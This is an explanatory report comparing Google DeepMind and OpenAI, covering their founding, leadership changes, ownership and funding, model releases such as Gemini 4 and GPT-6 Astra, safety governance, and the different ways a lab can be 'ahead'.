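# Google DeepMind and OpenAI compared: leadership, research strategy and how to judge which lab is ahead

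## The two labs and what it means for one to be ahead

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier labs, meaning organisations whose best general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model is the most capable in the world or close to it. Google DeepMind is the AI division of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. OpenAI is a separate company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. The two have traded the lead since 2022. A third frontier lab, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also at or near the top in December 2026, so there may be times when neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI is ahead.

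### DeepMind and Google Brain

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do intellectual work in general rather than a single task. Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people at the time thought this "a farfetched science fiction technology". Google bought the company in January 2014, for roughly $500 million according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). DeepMind nevertheless stayed largely independent of its owner.

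DeepMind became famous for science and games. AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go, AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games, and AlphaFold solved a 50-year-old problem about how proteins fold, which led to a Nobel prize. But Bergen and Purnell (2025) point out in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* that this kind of research added little to Google's profits for several years.

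Google had a second AI group, Google Brain, in the United States. In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design used in every modern large language model (a model that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text). Brain and DeepMind had the same owner, but The Next Web described them as two camps with an internal rivalry.

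### OpenAI as a counterweight

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they worried about Google. Their private emails are the best evidence of this worry. Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, alleging that it had strayed from its mission and become beholden to Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI replied by publishing some of the founders' correspondence, as Fortune (2024) reported. More came out as court exhibits, which the archive Tech Emails indexes.

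In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether to start "a Manhattan Project for AI". On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole founding team. Two years later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and used it to argue against giving Musk too much control of OpenAI.

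The founders wrote these emails to each other years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of motive than any launch announcement. Still, both sides in the lawsuit had an interest in which emails the public saw. The emails also show that concern about Google was only one of the founders' motives. In his June 2015 plan, Altman wrote of AI for "individual empowerment" and of safety as a first-class requirement.

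In its first years, OpenAI looked like the weaker lab, even to its backers. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". The resources did change, as OpenAI opened a for-profit arm in March 2019 and Microsoft then invested.

### ChatGPT, the code red and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to a New York Times report relayed by 9to5Google in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. Management feared that people would take their questions to a chatbot instead of to search, Google's main business. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, moved teams from several departments onto AI prototypes and products. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin,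 to help. Fortune (2023) noted that Pichai, whom journalists often credit with the phrase "code red", denied using it but did not deny that someone in management had.

Google already had a chatbot in the works. Pichai said in 2025 that the company had held it back because it "still had a lot of issues", and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later.

On April 20, 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis told staff that the new unit had to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. The two groups had in fact already begun to cooperate on a secret project called Gemini, according to The Decoder, in *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. After the merger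 Gemini became the main business of the lab, and the first Gemini model appeared in December 2023. (Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over.)

### How a frontier model is made

A lab starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Finally, the lab tests what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, and releases it, often to a small group first.

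Gemini is Google's family of such models. The smaller, cheaper ones are called Flash, and the large ones of late 2026 are Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon. OpenAI's family is the GPT series, which most people use through ChatGPT. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", after the transformer, which Google invented.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, illustrates the whole process. Its pretraining and later stages were together OpenAI's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Reinforcement learning trained the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass a set of alignment tests, which check whether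 a model acts as its developers intend, and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely. OpenAI also delayed the public release to add safety tests because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A few organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days.

Google followed a similar pattern. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google announced in July 2026 that its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" was under way for Gemini 4. On September 30 Google unveiled Argon, but only for a small group of cybersecurity specialists. At both companies, a model exists and does useful work for some time before the public can try it.

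### Four meanings of "ahead"

People who argue about which lab is ahead often mean different things by "ahead". They may mean that a lab has the best released model, the best internal model, the most important research ideas, or the best position to make the next advance. Both labs have led on one of these while trailing on another.

A released-model lead is an advantage measured on models that outsiders can use. It is the easiest kind to check, since anyone can test both labs' products on the same questions. Google had such a lead in late 2025. Gemini 3 came out in mid-November and rose to the top of LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from competing models, and of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On December 1 Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, three years after Google declared its own. But he also told staff in a memo that an unreleased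 OpenAI reasoning model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal evaluations and would come out the following week. Goldman reported this, citing The Information's account of the memo.

Altman's comparison does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had an internal lead, which is an advantage in models and methods that a lab has not released. He was comparing OpenAI's unreleased model with Google's released one. An internal lead would have to be measured against whatever Google had unreleased in the same week, and OpenAI had no way to test that.

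Autumn 2026 is a clearer case, though only in hindsight. On October 28, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, Google's even newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked only third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Models of this size take more than three weeks to make, so OpenAI and Anthropic were very probably well on with their stronger models when Google took first place. Some internal models are never released. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September over what Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, called security issues, so the public could never measure it.

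"Released" is also used loosely here. Only selected users had access to Carbon when it took first place. The same was true of Argon, which *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced as "rolling out soon".

A lab leads in research ideas when the methods that everybody later uses began there. The clearest example is Google in November 2022. It had invented the transformer, and most observers regarded it as the world leader in AI research, yet it had no chatbot on the market to compete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had built on the transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had told Musk in a January 2018 email that other labs can copy a published algorithm almost at once, and that an algorithm is worth little without the computers to run it at scale. An idea may therefore help a rival as much as the lab that had it, unless that lab keeps it secret or acts on it first.

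The best position is harder to judge. The lab that holds it is the one best equipped to make the next decisive advance, meaning a new method or system that changes what the best models can do and that rivals then have to adopt. In August 2026 Google seemed to have a strong position but weak models. Its next large model, which Pichai had promised for June, had not appeared, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the company as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis nevertheless told staff, in a message included in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Google was the only company with "the full stack", from infrastructure and cloud computing to models and applications. A departing executive can be expected to sound optimistic, but Bergen and Purnell, writing from outside the company, had already listed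 much the same advantages, including data from search and YouTube, steady profits, and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. OpenAI, by contrast, projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

Later results give the claim some support. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that eight weeks after that message, Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at 53 points, 23 more than Google's previous large model. Google had been pretraining Gemini 4 all along, so in August its released models were a poor guide to what it could do. But calling a lab well positioned is a forecast, and it can be wrong. Google also had most of these advantages in 2022, and OpenAI still released its chatbot first.

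### Where a lead comes from

All four kinds of lead have the same chain of causes. Owners provide money and decide how long they will wait for a return. The money pays for researchers and for compute, the processing power used to train, test and run models. Leaders and researchers then choose their research bets, the few approaches that get most of the staff and chips. Compute limits the number and size of these bets. Research automation, in which AI systems propose, run and judge the experiments that produce the next AI systems, increasingly adds to the human effort. The final results are models and discoveries.

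OpenAI's early history shows how money and research bets together shaped its progress. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that AGI required fast enough computers, and that capital was the biggest thing outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI had set out to be an alternative to Google but was running on Google's computers, and by December 2018 Altman was negotiating to move its computing to Microsoft. His update on the negotiations also listed OpenAI's projects, with a program that played the video game Dota and a robot hand ahead of "fast progress on language". Language turned out to be the most important bet, and after 2019 OpenAI had the money to pursue it at scale.

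Google's case is different because the company was rich throughout and designed its own chips. In 2023 it merged its two AI labs and put nearly all of the new lab's effort into large general-purpose models. Money and compute were evidently not enough by themselves. A successful product in turn brings in revenue for the next round of development, and a rival's success can frighten an owner into spending more or reorganising. OpenAI predicted that ChatGPT would earn it nearly $10 billion in 2025, and ChatGPT's success pushed Google into the merger.

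Research automation is the newest part of the chain and the least visible from outside. OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, but outsiders can infer little from this about how much time or labour those models saved.

Outsiders can test released models and read published papers, but for everything else they depend on what companies choose to announce and what employees leak, and the two do not always agree. When Google unveiled Argon, its head of Gemini products, Tulsee Doshi, told Axios that many Google employees already relied on the model for their hardest coding and research problems. The same day, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that some employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

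## Who owns and funds each lab

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, pays for its work and appoints its head. OpenAI has many shareholders, but a nonprofit foundation with a minority of the shares chooses its board. The founders of both labs wanted to keep control of AGI away from ordinary investors, and both labs gave up much of that protection as they took in more money.

### DeepMind's place inside Google

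DeepMind's founders attached two conditions to its sale to Google in 2014. One was an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which reportedly gave an ethics board, rather than Google, control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The other was a pledge that barred military use of DeepMind's technology. Most of the detail comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which a former Google employee summarised in FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*.

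On this description, the agreement's weakness was that it would matter only once somebody had decided that a system counted as AGI, and there is no agreed test for that. Until then, Google owned the lab and paid for its staff and computers.

The founders also tried to get the lab back out of Google, but Google refused. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for a spin-out, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which also draws on Mallaby. FutureSearch dates the talks to 2019–2021 and describes the aim as an independent entity for DeepMind's research. Hoffman's $1 billion would not last long at today's spending levels, since OpenAI expects to use up 45 times as much cash in 2026 alone.

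The 2023 merger with Google Brain brought DeepMind fully inside Google. In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into the lab "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). The lab also took in the teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, the tools outside developers use to access Google's models (Digital Watch, *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*). By August 2026 the head of the lab was responsible for the Gemini app as well as the models and research.

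At a staff meeting on August 6, the lab's leaders announced that several nontechnical teams would move the other way, from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. A responsibility team of about 90 people would join Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Google's own reason for the 2024 transfer, that such people should work close to the models, supports their worry.

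The day before that meeting, Pichai had announced that DeepMind would not get a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over as a Google senior vice president reporting to Pichai, while Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step" in a long trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting from London to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

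Google also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the lab. This is compatible with research autonomy, if that means the head of the lab chooses its research. But Pichai chooses the head, so the arrangement doesn't protect the lab from him.

Kavukcuoglu's new title probably changed less than the reaction to it suggests, since five of Cai's sources said he had already been overseeing model development for more than a year. The departures announced the same day may matter more for research, because some of the leaders who left had given their staff unusual freedom to work on projects unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects. FutureSearch estimated an 80% chance that DeepMind will still be a distinct unit under a senior vice president at the end of 2027.

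### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to company

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders and could not pay out profits. In 2019 it opened a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure. Microsoft eventually committed more than $13 billion.

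The cap became a problem as OpenAI needed to raise more money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shareholders whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. OpenAI was also under time pressure because SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion funding round, had reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

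OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the cap on profits, and in exchange the Foundation received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The Foundation and Microsoft now own smaller shares of OpenAI. In early 2026 the company raised about $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which gave new investors about a seventh of it. If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought more stock, the Foundation would have about 22% and Microsoft about 23%. The Foundation controls the company whatever its percentage, because it holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove all the directors.

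Microsoft has commercial rights in OpenAI but cannot choose its directors or its research. It can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and in 2025 OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A revision in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company, and capped the total revenue share OpenAI pays Microsoft. Microsoft also builds competing AI products, so one competitor can already benefit from any lead OpenAI's models have.

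Musk sued to undo the conversion but lost at trial in spring 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI still filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It is now aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

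### How much money each side has

Alphabet earns far more than OpenAI, but in 2026 it began to spend more than it takes in. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that it had third-quarter revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion. Its capital spending, on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, reached $51.4 billion, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after this spending, was minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter.

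Alphabet has filled the gap by selling shares and borrowing. In June it raised $84.8 billion in equity. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that third-quarter capital spending was 121% of the cash the business generated, and that Alphabet had sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. The company expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031.

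These totals overstate what DeepMind has to spend, because the same data centres also run search, YouTube and Google Cloud, whose customers include rival labs. Alphabet does not publish DeepMind's budget.

OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), nearly three times the figure a year earlier. But its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of sales.

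The loss figure is approximate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) explains that it is an adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs, and that it was calculated from profit margins reported by the Wall Street Journal. A later article, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), gives $13.5 billion for the quarter, perhaps because it counts more of the costs. By either figure, OpenAI lost in one quarter most of the $14 billion it had projected losing in all of 2026.

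Since then growth has stalled. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. (Annualised revenue is the sales of a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year.) OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which Huxiu reports is 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion.

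A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at the forecast burn rate. The larger worry is OpenAI's commitment to buy $750 billion of computing infrastructure through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is almost four times OpenAI's current annual revenue each year. OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow several times over or investors keep covering the difference. If investors stop, it will have to renegotiate, and would probably scale back its largest planned training runs first.

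### What the money does to research

The usual argument for Google is that a rich parent company can wait for research to make money. DeepMind's scientists could pursue open-ended research for years without worrying much about revenue. When Axios asked Hassabis in early 2026 whether he felt pressure to earn money from sources such as advertising, he said the lab felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions".

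OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Landymore, Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". The ads now bring in about 6% of revenue. OpenAI's income depends much more directly on its latest model than Alphabet's does. GPT-6.2 came out on November 17 to poor reviews from several early testers, and within three weeks insiders were blaming it for OpenAI's flat revenue, just as the company was trying to raise money. The plateau had begun before the launch, so the model cannot be the whole explanation. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well in AI without having the best one.

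For most of 2026, Google DeepMind did not make good use of whatever freedom its rich parent company gave it. Its large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates, which engineers blamed on failing to prioritize coding. One of them told Nolan that in 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A DeepMind employee who had worked on model training gave much the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*.

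DeepMind did not have to fund itself, but it did have to help protect the search business that funded it. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet will want its AI lab to defend that revenue. OpenAI had no such business to defend. Its need for paying customers may even have helped its research, since developers were willing to pay for coding tools, and coding turned out to be the skill on which many other products depend.

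DeepMind also had to share Google's limited supply of AI chips, and one of Cai's sources described tension between the lab and Google Cloud over who would get them. Two others said that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for areas such as coding. Brin, who has no executive title, had been urging key staff for months to commit fully to Gemini, which leaves less room for the open-ended work that DeepMind's parent company once funded.

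Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees at a low point, and Google disputes part of them. It told Axios that morale was not causing the shortfalls in its models, that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. But a spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company needed to improve on coding.

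Google fell well behind and lost well-known researchers, but Alphabet's money still paid for the Gemini 4 training run that brought it back into contention. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, are already hesitating after only two months of flat revenue. A rich parent therefore gives a lab time to recover from mistakes, but not the freedom to choose its research without regard to the parent's business.

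Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading after it reported third-quarter results, erasing over $280 billion of market value. Analyst Luke Lango wrote that Alphabet was funding the build-out "with shareholders’ money instead of its own cash". Shareholders can sell, but they can hardly force the company to change course, because Page and Brin hold special shares with about half of the votes. A stock market listing would make OpenAI easier to fund, but it too would have to answer to investors every quarter.

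### What safety bodies can stop

OpenAI's structure gives a safety body more formal power than Google's does. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can demand extra safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow it. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

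Two facts give reason to doubt how much this would matter in a real conflict. The Foundation's board and the company's board consist mostly of the same people, so the Foundation is largely supervising itself. In November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra this September, but its managers appear to have wanted that, so the case does not show whether the committee could stop a release they were determined to make. A stock market listing would make halting a model more consequential, because it could then reduce the company's market value by billions in a day.

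Google has no outside body with a comparable veto. The 2014 ethics board was supposed to have power over Google itself, at least on AGI. FutureSearch argues that the barriers have since been removed one by one, and that nothing now prevents DeepMind from doing any business that Google does. This is slightly overstated, because Google still publishes safety rules and employs people to test its models against them, though its managers can change those rules. In 2018, after employees protested against a defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. The responsibility team can warn of a danger, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai decide what to do about it.

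Some employees have tried to act as a check on Google themselves. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff began seeking union recognition, which Google has declined to grant voluntarily.

The two labs' structures made no visible difference to how they dealt with the Pentagon, though this is a rough comparison. Nolan reported that OpenAI signed an agreement similar to Google's, even though the OpenAI Foundation controls the company's board. The Foundation's special powers concern the safety and security of models and might not cover the choice of customers. Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon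 then ordered the military to stop using its products.

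## Who runs each lab, and what happens when leaders and researchers leave

Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai. Sam Altman is still chief executive of OpenAI, but its president, Greg Brockman, now manages most of the company day to day. Kavukcuoglu and Brockman both gained power in 2026, while many senior people were leaving their labs. The evidence that departures cause decline is weaker than it looks, although some observers took these departures as a sign of decline, especially at Google.

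### How Google DeepMind changed hands

Pichai and Hassabis announced the August 5 reorganisation in two memos that Google published together. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he was handing over his daily duties to focus on "the big picture". Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Hassabis stayed on as an adviser to Pichai and Kavukcuoglu and remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

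Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not blame the change on its late models. Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* reported that Alphabet also gave no details of what prompted the change or why four famous researchers left on the same day. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) noticed that Pichai used the word "momentum" in three of his memo's 30 sentences, and suspected that he was insisting on it too much to be convincing. A word count is weak evidence, but investors were uneasy too, and Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news.

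Hassabis may well have meant what he wrote, because he had been moving away from Gemini for years. Two people told Cai that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after he got the project going in 2023. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the company had also been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news "doesn't mean much", since Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab.

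### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for more than 13 years. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and WaveNet, which generates realistic speech. In 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products. He moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Semafor reported at the time that he had been briefing people around Google on where the models' abilities were likely to lead.

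He was also DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI to other companies. One source told Cai that senior people at Google Cloud cheered his promotion because they expected him to steer Gemini towards products. In his memo, Hassabis named one other executive he would advise, Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app.

Sergey Brin has no executive title, but he has a lot of influence as Google's co-founder. In April 2026 he told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin had pushed resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself without human help. Another said he had backed Kavukcuoglu's rise. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, which summarises a report based on a dozen insiders, says the reorganisation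 cemented his return to influence. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his role.

In practice, Kavukcuoglu decides what goes into Gemini, while Pichai decides who leads the lab and what the rest of Google needs from it. Brin can get people and chips moved to a project he believes in. Hassabis has prestige and access to all three men, but an Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would have few direct reports, so he has to persuade people he used to be able to direct.

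### OpenAI since the 2023 board crisis

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 still affects OpenAI's leadership. The nonprofit's board removed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) attributes the dispute to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release new models. Brockman resigned in solidarity within hours and returned with Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

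Many of the lab's technical leaders left over the following year. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind, left in May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki succeeded him. Wingfield reported in *OpenAI’s Weird Week* that three more leaders announced their exits in a single week in September: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, who led research; and Barret Zoph, who led the later stages of training. Mark Chen is now chief research officer.

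OpenAI's exits in 2026 were mostly on the business side. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*, lists them from reporting by The Verge. In April the company lost the head of its video generator Sora, its vice president for science, and the technology chief of its business applications. Its head of marketing and Fidji Simo, who ran product and business and was in effect second in command, went on medical leave. In August the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after eight months, and Brad Lightcap, for years the chief operating officer, announced that he was leaving.

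These departures had different causes, and not all of them reflect on the company. Simo stepped down in July because a chronic illness had become much worse, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). She remains a part-time adviser. Lightcap left after eight years to start something new.

Brockman took over much of what the others had run. When Simo went on leave, he took charge of product strategy, which put ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex under one person. A later reorganisation gave him nearly all of the commercial operation. He now reports only to Altman. When CNBC asked him about the turnover, he replied, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", and presented the succession of leaders as a strength.

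It seems more likely that OpenAI turned to Brockman because he was available each time a post fell vacant than that it planned the change. Parekh thinks the company is deliberately turning itself from a research lab with celebrity executives into a company with one operator, ahead of its stock market listing. That is plausible, but nobody plans for an illness, and a company that had wanted a smaller top team would hardly have hired a chief revenue officer eight months earlier. One operator can decide faster than a committee, but OpenAI now depends heavily on Brockman, and running sales and products leaves him less time to think about research.

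In July OpenAI also merged its safety and research teams. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

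A safety team inside research can see problems while a model is still in training. But the person who judges whether a model is safe now reports to someone who also wants research to succeed. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the merger, which is some evidence that it could still hold a model back. Google's responsibility team, which moved out of DeepMind in August, is further from the models but no more independent, since it still works for Pichai.

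### Hassabis and Altman as leaders

Hassabis led DeepMind as a scientist. Three people familiar with the effort told Reuters that he had set a Nobel Prize as a business objective for the lab, and he won one in 2024 for AlphaFold. Under him, DeepMind pursued a wider range of research than its rivals. Insiders also told Reuters that he worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or a better position in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business or cared too much about long-term science.

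Some of Hassabis's staff found him distant. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini team's part of the office, whereas Brin was "incredibly hands-on". A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". A Google spokesperson replied that he was "present", was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and worked across both time zones. Both accounts may be accurate. Hassabis had given up managing Gemini, so the people working on it would have seen little of him, and the views of two critics may not be typical of a lab of thousands.

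Altman is good at raising money, making deals and creating urgency, as he showed in his 2015 pitch to Musk, his negotiations with Microsoft and his code red of December 2025. His staff were loyal when he most needed it, and nearly all of them threatened to leave when the board dismissed him. The board's complaint about his candour is the most serious criticism of his leadership on record. Unlike the complaints about Hassabis, it came from named people who were formally responsible for judging him.

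Altman and Hassabis both left the daily running of their labs to a deputy. But Altman kept the top job and can still redirect the whole company within a day. Hassabis never had that power over Google and needed Pichai's agreement for anything that affected it. He did not get that agreement when he wanted to take DeepMind out of Google.

Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, told his followers in August that Google needed to catch up on coding, and that Hassabis cared more about research directions such as world models, which learn to simulate an environment. If he is right, replacing Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu should make DeepMind more competitive in the short run, but perhaps less likely to produce another scientific advance like AlphaFold.

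### The researchers who left Google

Noam Shazeer, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals shared the technical leadership of Gemini until June 2026. By August 5, all three had left Google.

Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left first. He joined OpenAI in June, less than two years after Google paid billions of dollars to hire him and his team from the startup he led. In the same week John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, said he would join Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed him there.

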